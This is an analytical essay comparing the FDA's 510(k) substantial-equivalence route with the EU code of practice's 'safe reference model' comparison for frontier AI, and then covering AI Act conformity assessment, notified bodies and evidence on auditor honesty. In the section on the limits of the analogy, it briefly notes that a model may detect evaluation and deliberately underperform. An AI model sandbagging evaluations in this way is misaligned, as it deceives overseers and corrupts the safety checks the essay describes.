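Under the 510(k) route, a new device takes the same class as a device already on the market, its predicate, if the FDA finds the two "substantially equivalent". The manufacturer picks the predicate and argues that the devices are equivalent, and the FDA accepts or rejects the argument before the new device goes on sale. The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models contains a similar idea.

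### The 510(k) test

A manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. According to the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guidance document, the agency then has to settle these questions:

1. Is the predicate valid? It must be a device that was lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976, that the FDA has moved down from class III, or that itself came through the 510(k) route.
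2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the claim fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, with no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the claim fails.
5. If they don't, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

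Suppose a company makes a catheter from a new plastic. The intended use is the same as the earlier catheter's but the material is different, so the FDA goes on to question 4. If the only question is how much force the tube can take, the FDA had the same question about the earlier catheter, and a bench test can answer it. If the new plastic slowly releases a drug, the FDA would have to ask a question it never asked about the earlier catheter, and the claim would probably fail.

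The Institute of Medicine explains that a new device can have the "same intended use" as an earlier one even if it has different "indications for use", such as a different group of patients, as long as its basic medical purpose stays the same. Only about 15% of the class II and III submissions from 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, so most did not raise the harder questions that come with new technology. The FDA cleared about 90% of class I and II submissions.

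### Why the choice of predicate matters

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a guide to AI imaging products, notes that the predicate determines not only the class but also the special controls and the safety and effectiveness information that the manufacturer needs. A company with two plausible predicates may therefore be choosing between two sets of tests. It can ask FDA reviewers in advance whether they agree with its choice.

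The FDA can reject a predicate that doesn't match, but it can't tell the manufacturer to use a better one. The Institute of Medicine points out that a device worse than the current state of the art can still reach the market if its maker finds an eligible predicate that is no better. Devices that aren't on the market can still serve as predicates, and the FDA has estimated that 29% of the devices it cleared never went on sale or are no longer available.

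A recalled device can usually serve as the earlier product. The law excludes devices that the FDA removed from the market and devices that a court found adulterated or misbranded. Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily, so those recalls don't trigger the exclusion.

Some manufacturers have also combined predicates, citing one device for its intended use and another for its technology. The FDA grew worried about these "split" predicates after an internal analysis found more reports of harm, on average, for devices that cited more than five predicates. It proposed restricting the practice, and industry groups said this could discourage innovation. The FDA now accepts multiple predicates in some cases, such as when a company combines features from devices that share an intended use.

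A manufacturer filing a 510(k) faces a different temptation from a developer that classifies its own product. FDA staff review every 510(k) claim, so a false claim is risky, but the manufacturer can search thousands of old devices for the true claim that suits it best.

### How small differences add up

Each newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next. The Institute of Medicine calls this "piggybacking". Since 1990, when Congress approved the practice, manufacturers haven't needed to show that their device resembles anything sold before 1976. Critics call it "predicate creep" when small differences between successive devices add up to a large one that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

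The cause is that device B can be close to A, and C close to B, without C being close to A. Suppose the tests for some implant can't detect a complication rate up to 10% higher than the predicate's. If each new version is worse than the last by that much, seven comparisons in a row will look fine, but the seventh new version will have a complication rate 1.1^7, or about 1.95, times that of the original.

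That is the worst case. Devices can also get better at each step, and Congress expected the standard to rise as the products on the market improved. But the test doesn't require improvement, and it doesn't measure how much a device differs from the first one in the chain.

Manufacturers also modify devices after clearance, and they largely decide for themselves whether a modification, or a series of them, is significant enough to need a new 510(k). The device on sale can therefore come to differ from the one the FDA reviewed, which the Institute calls device "creep".

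Surgical mesh, which the FDA put in class II as a single type, is a well-documented example. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Of the 74 meshes with available predicate information, half had 33 or more ancestors, spread over an average of seven generations, and one had 165. Of the 400 earlier devices in the network, 97% descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976.

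Ethicon's Mersilene had the most descendants of the six, with 183. It was on sale before manufacturers had to show that a device was safe and effective, and the FDA's website has no evidence about its safety. Two of the meshes descended from it were later recalled for flaws in design or materials, and 12 more meshes descend from those two.

Across the whole network, Zargar and Carr found three meshes with such recalls: Composix Kugel and two versions of a mesh called PROCEED. They had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls. By then, Composix Kugel had 24 descendants and the PROCEED meshes had 13 and 10. Of the 74 recent meshes, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three, and five from all three.

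These links don't prove that the newer meshes had the same flaws. A manufacturer might cite a recalled mesh for its weave but use a different coating, and Zargar and Carr counted equivalence claims, not injuries. More worryingly, they looked for test results behind the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no clinical data for any of them. Two were from before 1976, six had no public summary, and the other three had summaries that mentioned bench tests.

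### Recalls and predicates

Two studies that appeared in the same issue of a medical journal in January 2023 looked for a similar pattern across all kinds of device. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), Everhart and colleagues examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had been through a class I or class II recall. (Recall classes run the opposite way from device classes, so class I is the most serious.)

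The average device cited 2.6 predicates, the newest of them 3.6 years old. The researchers measured how the chance of a recall varied with the predicates:

| Feature of the predicates | Change in the chance of a recall | Relative to the 11.4% average |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.31 percentage points | +81.2% |
| More predicates (one standard deviation) | +1.25 points | +11.0% |
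| Older newest predicate (one standard deviation) | −0.78 points | −6.8% |

The largest effect applies only to the 0.8% of devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, while 93.9% cited predicates with none. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.84 to 15.77 points.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues started instead from 156 devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127, and 56 of those devices (44.1%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own. They also built a matched control group for comparison. Devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

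The absolute risk could still be small. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%, had class I recalls. If ordinary devices of some type had that risk, the risk for similar devices with recalled predicates would be about 2%.

Neither 2023 study shows that bad predicates cause recalls. Makers of infusion pumps tend to cite other infusion pumps as predicates, and if pumps are unusually prone to failure, both the new pump and its predicate are more likely to be recalled. A company with poor quality control may also cite its own earlier product, and both may be recalled for that reason. Matching can remove some of these differences, but only those the researchers could measure. Everhart and colleagues also used an algorithm to extract predicates from public documents. It may have missed some, or picked up devices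 that a manufacturer mentioned for another reason.

Eric Henry, an adviser at a law firm, made further criticisms in an interview for *Expert*, a trade news article (Schmitt, 2023). He said that "recall" is a broad term that includes corrections to products that stay on sale, and that a recall may result from a change the manufacturer made after clearance. The point about corrections weakens the study by Everhart and colleagues more than the one by Kadakia and colleagues, which concentrated on class I recalls, an approach Henry suggested. The point about later changes is a good reason not to assume that a flaw passed from one device to the next, but it doesn't explain why the devices with recalled predicates did so much worse than the control group. Henry himself advised manufacturers to keep monitoring their predicates after clearance.

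The FDA defends the route by saying that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices have a class I or II recall in any year. That annual rate is consistent with the 11.4% in the larger study, because the devices in that study had between two and 18 years in which they could be recalled. A steady 1.2% a year adds up to about 11% over ten years.

Critics cite an earlier study of 113 of the most serious recalls, summarised in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, which found that 80 (71%) involved 510(k) devices. But nearly all reviewed devices use that route, so a high share is unsurprising. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. Full approval applies to the most dangerous devices, so this doesn't mean the stricter review works worse.

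### The dispute over the route

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process. In 2011, the Institute found that the process establishes only whether a new device is equivalent to an older one, "not the new device's safety and effectiveness". It also found that FDA data systems were too poor for the agency to trace the chain of decisions behind a clearance. The Institute concluded that the process couldn't ensure that devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

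Shapiro (2014), a lawyer who specialises in FDA matters, rejects that conclusion in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* and argues that the 1976 law was unworkable as written. The FDA needed 14 years to classify the existing device types, and it issued very few of the performance standards that Congress had expected to control class II. Comparing new devices with earlier ones spared the FDA an unmanageable number of premarket approvals, and the agency can still demand clinical data when it needs them.

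Shapiro is persuasive about the workload, and comparison is a sensible method when the predicate has a long, good record. The Institute's objection is strongest when the predicate has no such record, as with the devices whose clearance traces back to Mersilene. The FDA cleared even some class III devices, including certain metal-on-metal hip joints, through the 510(k) route because it hadn't finished reviewing the old device types. Shapiro treats this as a transitional problem, but it lasted for decades, and Schmitt names metal-on-metal hips alongside pelvic mesh among the high-profile cases of injury linked to 510(k) devices.

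One possible compromise is to keep the comparison but choose the earlier devices more carefully. In 2018 the FDA considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It dropped the focus on age after public comments, explaining that an old implant may have years of safety data, while a recent software product may have better security. Everhart and colleagues found that devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, which also suggests that a newer predicate isn't automatically better.

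The September 2023 draft instead recommends choosing a predicate that

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods,
- has continued to perform safely, judging by reports of injuries and malfunctions,
- has no unresolved safety problem related to its design or use, and
- has had no design-related recall.

For instance, if injury reports show that an infusion pump's battery often fails, the manufacturer of a new pump should look for another predicate. If there isn't one, the manufacturer should explain how its design avoids the problem. The FDA would also like manufacturers to describe their choice of predicate in the public summary.

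This is sensible advice, but it would not be binding even in final form, and it leaves the legal test unchanged. It also doesn't seem to be a priority. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the predicate guidance on a list of documents "under construction", separate from the A-list of documents the FDA's device centre intends to publish that year and the B-list of those it will publish if resources permit.

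### Predicates for AI devices

AI devices form chains of predicates faster than meshes did. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) route. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. The meshes in Zargar and Carr's study cited predicates about 4.5 years old on average. At those rates, seven generations would take about 32 years for mesh and 15 for AI devices.

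Young predicates also have short safety records. The three recalled meshes were on sale for at least three years before their recalls, so a manufacturer looking at a two-year-old predicate could easily miss a similar flaw. Software faults may be found sooner than problems with an implant, and companies can fix them with an update. But a diagnostic program that misses a few more tumours than it should may not malfunction in an obvious way that people would report.

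More than a third of the predicates (50 of 141) didn't use machine learning. The FDA can still find a machine-learning device equivalent to one of these if the new technology raises no different questions of safety. For some products, finding that it raises none is generous. A conventional program that measures a tumour follows rules its engineers wrote, while a learned model may fail on patients or scanners that were rare in its training data. A reviewer could treat this risk as a new question, or as the old question of accuracy and ask for more test results.

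Only 14 of the 141 predicates (9.9%) supported two or more of the 2024 clearances, so there was no AI equivalent of Mersilene that year. A one-year study can't show, however, how many devices will eventually descend from a predicate. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo.

Clinical evidence is also thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023 and found randomised trials for six. Two AI products can each be equivalent to their predicates and still give different results. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyses plaque in heart arteries, warns that clearance doesn't establish that current products give comparable measurements or benefit patients.

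The FDA has one tool that limits drift after clearance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates to the algorithm, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 devices.

### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lets developers make a claim based on comparison with an earlier model. Independent experts drafted the code, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The comparison removes some of those duties but leaves the model in the systemic-risk tier.

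The older model in the comparison is a "safe reference model". To qualify with regard to a particular risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, it must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the publication of the code's safety chapter on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the Commission's AI Office has received the report on it.
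2. The developer making the comparison has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk from the model is unacceptable.

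The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" with regard to that risk if it meets three more:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
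3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A developer that can claim an earlier model's tier is exempt from several requirements in the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before launch or give them free access afterwards. It can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and the public summary of that report. It must still write the report and explain in it how both models meet the conditions.

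Suppose a company's reference model scores 62% on a biology benchmark and 48% on a cybersecurity benchmark, and its new model scores 60% and 55%. The company could claim similarity for biological risk and skip the outside evaluation of that risk. It would still need an outside evaluation of cyberattack risk, because a seven-point increase is hard to call minor. If the new model were among its most capable, the company would also have to provide the six-monthly updates, because the exemption from them requires similarity for every risk the company has identified.

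A company's new flagship model will rarely qualify, since it should score higher than anything before it. The rule is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions, for which a full outside evaluation might well be a waste.

### How far the analogy with devices holds

| | 510(k) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier product | Any valid predicate, including a competitor's | A safe reference model that the developer knows in detail |
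| Products from before the rules | Devices on sale before May 1976 | Models on sale before 10 July 2025 |
| Required match | Same intended use, and at least as safe and effective | No materially different risk scenario, and no higher benchmark scores |
| Who accepts the claim | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which reports its reasons to the AI Office |
| Benefit | The predicate's class | Fewer duties within the same tier |
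| If the earlier product turns out to be unsafe | It often remains a valid predicate | The developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped |

The code is stricter than the 510(k) route in several ways. A developer can't search the market for a convenient match, because it rarely has a rival's parameters unless the rival has published them. The six-month rule also means that a reference model's failure has consequences for the models that relied on it, whereas a mesh's recall never affected the later devices cleared by comparison with it.

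Whether chains can form is less clear. A model that had no outside evaluation may not have had the "full" assessment that a reference model needs, since the European Commission's text refers to the skipped steps as parts of that assessment. On that reading, every comparison must be with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025, so small increases can't accumulate over generations. But a developer could argue that it completed everything the code required of it. If the AI Office accepted that argument, "minor increases" could add up as they can for implants. The exception for older models has the same weakness as the one for pre-1976 devices, because a model can qualify without having been assessed under the code.

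The developer also judges its own claim so, as with under-classification of products, a mistake removes the outside check that might have revealed it.

The analogy is weakest in measuring similarity. A 510(k) comparison starts from a shared intended use, so reviewers know what to test. A general-purpose model has no such use, so the developer has to imagine how people might misuse it, and the benchmarks may miss important cases. Two models with equal scores may still differ, because both are near the maximum on an easy test or because one improves far more when users give it better tools. Unlike a catheter, a model may also detect that it is being evaluated and underperform, which the code lists as a form of deception.

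Context also changes faster for models. If hackers build software that makes the reference model much better at breaking into networks, that model becomes more dangerous without any change to its parameters. Matching it would then no longer be evidence that a new model is safe. The condition about "reasonable grounds" should cover this, provided that the developer keeps checking for such changes.

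Withdrawing a model can be easier or harder than recalling a device. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, while surgeons may have to leave a faulty mesh in place because removing it is riskier. But if the company has released the model's parameters for download, it can't get the copies back. Models can also be related more directly than devices. Two meshes may have nothing linking them but paperwork, whereas a model made by further training an older one starts with the older model's parameters and may keep its flaws.

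### Risk relative to other companies' models

Some frontier companies' safety frameworks also refer to risk relative to models already released, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, includes a "similarly safe or safer" section in its sample framework. A developer can use such comparisons to argue either that its new model is safe because it resembles one that proved safe, or that it adds little danger because people can already get the same help elsewhere, even if that help is dangerous.

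The code applies the second argument to theft. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, a model is exempt from the code's security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

The argument is much riskier as a general reason to relax safeguards. It lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, and it gives each company a reason to describe its rivals' models as dangerous and its own as similar. A second dangerous model can add to the harm if it is cheaper, easier to use or available to more people. Unlike a 510(k) claim, the argument doesn't require anyone to have found the earlier product acceptable.

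## Accredited third parties and the EU's conformity routes

Outside bodies rarely decide which risk tier an AI product belongs to, and for most stand-alone systems in the EU they don't check conformity either. Notified bodies for medical devices have more influence, because they also review the class the manufacturer chose.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 43 of the AI Act assigns each kind of high-risk system a route for proving conformity. Much depends on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows them is legally presumed to have met the requirements they cover. The table follows the amended text as Osborne Clarke reproduces it.

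| High-risk system | Who checks conformity |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards (or the Commission's substitute, common specifications) applied in full | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body of the developer's choice |
| The same, but for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
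| The other seven areas on the high-risk list, such as employment and education | The developer |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names |

Under internal control, the developer checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as the documentation describes. A notified body would do much of the same work, but it can also run tests, ask for the training data and, if other checks are not enough, get access to the trained model.

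So the company behind a CV-ranking tool both picks the risk tier and assesses its own compliance. Lawmakers explained in the Act's original recitals that professional certifiers had experience of product safety, while the listed risks were of a different nature. That is reasonable, since a firm that has spent decades testing boilers has no obvious way to tell whether a hiring program discriminates. But it means that even an honest declaration of "high-risk" does not trigger a third-party assessment.

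The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas without a new law, but it has to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The extension would change who checks these products, but the developer would still choose the tier.

Under the biometric rule, every developer of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body until the standards are available. After that, a developer that applies the standards in full can do without one. Demand for assessments is therefore likely to be strongest at the start, when the fewest notified bodies are ready, and may then shrink. That prospect gives these bodies little incentive to hire AI specialists.

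A certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning, its developer can describe the expected changes in advance so that they don't require a new assessment, much as device manufacturers do with the FDA's change control plans.

### Borrowed routes for regulated products

For AI in products, the Act relies on procedures that lawmakers wrote for toys, lifts, radios and medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body, which vouches for the competence of assessors, mapped all of these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). They found that all eight standard procedures in EU product law apply to at least some products containing AI, and that several involve no audit of the developer's quality management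 system. That system is central to the AI Act's own procedures because it covers matters such as how a company manages its data and follows up faults after launch.

The July 2026 amendments largely address this criticism. An assessment of an AI system under product law must now include the quality management system, with continuing surveillance by the notified body if one is involved. The European Union describes this in a recital as a "technical correction", but the change is more significant than that term suggests.

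Another criticism that still stands is that product laws mostly ignore the risk AI adds when they decide which products need an outside assessment. If a type of product was harmless enough to skip outside assessment before it contained AI, the AI inside it stays out of the high-risk tier. Jacobs and colleagues give a more troubling example from medical devices. Device law exempts custom-made devices, other than class III implants, from assessment by a notified body. Software custom-made for a patient can therefore skip that assessment even when it belongs to the highest device class because a wrong answer might kill the patient. The exemption made sense for braces shaped by hand, but it also keeps the AI in such software out of the high-risk tier.

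Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The amendments also clarify that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Such a product can therefore reach the market without a notified body assessing it.

### How many bodies can assess AI

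A company that wants to assess AI systems normally needs accreditation and then notification. A national body first attests to the company's competence, and a member state then tells the Commission and the other states that it has verified and designated the company. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, only notified bodies may carry out these assessments.

At least two companies have completed the accreditation step for biometrics. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. The Dutch accreditation council granted both, and both cover remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories by their biometric data. Neither company said that a member state had notified it. Under the European Commission's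 *Article 35*, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, and developers need that list, rather than a press release, to know which bodies they can use.

DEKRA urged developers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline. Four months later lawmakers moved the deadline for biometrics to December 2027, so companies that had prepared early to sell assessments would have to wait for most of their customers.

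Governments are responsible for part of the delay, because a body can't be notified until a notifying authority exists. Member states had until August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine had named both, 12 had made partial progress and six had named neither.

Many more bodies could assess AI in medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies designated under the EU's medical device and in vitro diagnostic laws. These bodies can assess AI under their existing designations only if the authorities have already checked them against certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence. They must also apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

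According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the high-risk rules for AI in products start to apply in August 2028. The article itself sets only the deadline for bodies to submit their applications, and doesn't make clear whether a body still waiting for a decision can keep working.

Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, complained that almost two years had passed with little done to set up national designation procedures, and warned that all its members might need a new designation. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association had already said a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Team-NB has an interest in quick designation because it represents reviewers, but the figures on national authorities support its complaint.

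The shortage is probably of official permission and of people who can assess both training data and medical devices such as heart valves. It doesn't seem to be a shortage of staff in general, since Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reported that notified bodies' staffing fell because they had less work. The permissions are also narrow. A new annex to the Act divides them by product law, by type of biometric system and by technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as agents. A body may assess only the types in its designation.

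### The Commission as the client

Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment.

The developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the testing to a notified body rather than its own staff. The developer pays that body directly. If the body does the job badly, the Commission can take the work away at once.

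If a frontier company sold call-centre software, built on its own model, that inferred callers' emotions from their voices, it would apparently have to accept the Commission's choice of notified body, although an ordinary software firm with the same product could choose any notified body. Few products will take this route, because biometrics is the only area on the high-risk list that involves notified bodies and the AI Office doesn't supervise AI in products such as medical devices. The Act also takes the choice of assessor away from developers of biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions.

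### Device classes that somebody reviews

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, is the nearest thing in European law to a shared decision about the tier. There are four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and 22 rules for choosing among them. The steps are as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies the rules to its device's intended purpose and proposes a class.
2. For class IIa and above, it applies to a notified body, which has to verify the proposed class when it reviews the application.
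3. If they disagree, Article 51 sends the dispute to the national authority where the manufacturer is based. That authority consults its counterpart in the notified body's country if the two are different.
4. A member state can also ask the Commission to decide the class of a device or a whole category, and the Commission can do so on its own initiative.

The EU's arrangement for medical devices is better than the AI Act's in one respect, because someone other than the manufacturer looks at the device's class before it goes on sale. A manufacturer that dislikes a notified body's answer can approach another, but it must disclose earlier refusals and any application it withdrew before a decision.

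Third-party review is weakest for class I. Most class I devices don't need a notified body, so when a manufacturer puts its software in class I, usually no notified body reviews that choice. Notified bodies can catch a IIb device misclassified as IIa, but they don't see a IIa device misclassified as class I, which is the mistake that saves the most money. National authorities can still find it later, and the law requires class I manufacturers to register, so the authorities at least know they exist.

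For software, the main classification rule is Rule 11.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment that may cause death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Informing decisions that may cause serious harm to health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Informing other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | IIb |
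| Monitoring other bodily processes | IIa |
| Anything else | I |

Under the previous law, most stand-alone medical software was in class I and its makers certified it themselves. Rule 11 moved nearly all software that informs a diagnosis or treatment to class IIa or higher, so companies that had never dealt with a notified body needed one. The EU had to give them more time, so software in this position can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if it doesn't change significantly and its maker applied to a notified body by the 2024 deadline.

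Read literally, the rule could push a lot of software into class III, because a missed diagnosis "may cause" death in many illnesses, including ones that patients usually recover from. Official guidance softens this by taking into account both how serious the patient's condition is and how much the doctor relies on the software's output. That is sensible, but the manufacturer again has to estimate risk to choose its own tier, even if a reviewer then looks at the estimate.

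Rule 11 also largely determines which medical software is high-risk under the AI Act. AI software that is itself a device in class IIa or above is high-risk because it generally needs a third-party assessment, while class I software normally isn't high-risk. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to change the device regulations would move some software to lower classes, and so would also take some AI products out of the high-risk tier. Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) supports the proposal's general aims but lists the planned reductions in scrutiny among its concerns. Team-NB's members have a financial interest here, since less scrutiny would mean less paid work for them, but that doesn't show their concerns are wrong.

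### What happened when plants couldn't pick their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives has nothing to do with software. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. They normally choose and pay the auditor, who takes readings of air and water pollution and reports them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. For those plants

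- auditors were no longer the plants' choice but came by random assignment,
- the auditors' money came from a central pool, at a fixed fee,
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit, which the study calls back-checks, and
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied.

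The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to roughly the 42nd percentile, a modest improvement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew about them.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. This fits the theory that a certifier skews its findings in a client's favor when that client controls its future business.

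It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The reforms were introduced together, so nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks. That matters for the AI Office's arrangement, in which the developer no longer chooses the assessor but still pays for the assessment, and there are no routine back-checks.

A bigger difficulty is that a back-check needs a right answer. Two engineers who measure dust from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but in the Delft experiment, people who used a decision tree to classify the harder AI systems agreed little more than chance would predict. A second opinion on such a case would therefore be weak evidence of whether the original assessor had been honest. Back-checks would work better for clear cases, or for measurable requirements such as a system's error rate. An authority could also slip products with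 a settled classification into an assessor's workload and check the results.

Truthful reports helped in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. Accurate audits won't change much if the authority never reads them.

### The implants that passed every visit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997 and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder later told police that his staff used the notice to hide the evidence. The fraud came out in 2010, when French government inspectors went to the factory after reports of ruptured implants.

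The implants were in the right tier. The EU had moved all breast implants into class III, its strictest class, in 2003, but the fraud continued for years afterwards. The higher tier gave the notified body more documents to review, but those documents described the approved gel, not the gel actually used in the implants.

TÜV Rheinland maintained, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, and the law at the time required little more than the firm had done. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. A German patient lost her case against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court found the firm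 negligent in 2021. The current device law requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

The PIP case involved fraud by the client, so it doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient. A 2012 investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* provides better evidence of leniency. Reporters invented a hip implant with the same kind of faults as a recalled one and offered it to notified bodies, and one in Slovakia was ready to approve it. A manufacturer can choose any notified body in Europe, so it needs to find only one that is willing to approve a faulty device.

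AI developers could show an assessor something other than what they sell even more easily than PIP did. PIP had to hide barrels, but a software company can submit one version for assessment and ship another the following week. The nearest equivalent of a surprise visit would be for the notified body to buy the product anonymously and compare its behaviour with that of the version it assessed.

### Outside reviewers at the FDA

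The United States has tried paid outside reviewers for medical devices since the late 1990s. Congress allowed the FDA to accredit organisations to review 510(k) submissions for many lower-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses the reviewer, negotiates a fee with it and doesn't pay the FDA's own fee. The reviewer sends a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision within 30 days.

US law describes the reviewer's task as recommending an initial classification for the device, because a successful 510(k) puts the device in the same class as its predicate. This is a rare example of a paid outsider giving a formal opinion on the tier itself.

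Few manufacturers accepted the offer, and outside reviewers have handled only a small minority of 510(k) submissions. FDA staff often repeated the outside reviewers' work, which removed much of the time saving, and the agency promised in its 2017 agreement with industry to stop doing this routinely. A similar programme for factory inspections did worse. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that accredited organisations had carried out two independent inspections in more than two and a half years. Companies saw little reason to pay for an inspection that might find violations when the FDA might not have inspected them for years.

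So few manufacturers used the American scheme that its record is weak evidence about whether paid reviewers are honest. A lenient reviewer also had less to offer manufacturers, since the FDA could reject its recommendation. The record does show how hard it is to make a voluntary scheme useful. Manufacturers gain little by paying for a review that the regulator will repeat, but if the regulator stops repeating it, the public has to trust a reviewer the manufacturer hired.

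### Evaluators and private verifiers for AI models

The EU is trying to raise the quality of outside evaluators for the most capable AI models before it has decided who should hire them. Under the code of practice for models with systemic risk, developers normally have to bring in independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, presents a report on a July workshop where the AI Office proposed a way of scoring evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations took part.

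The scores would cover an evaluator's qualifications and independence. A good evaluator would know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, know how to test models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants welcomed the proposal but had questions, and some suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The European Commission notes that the AI Office's views may change as the field develops.

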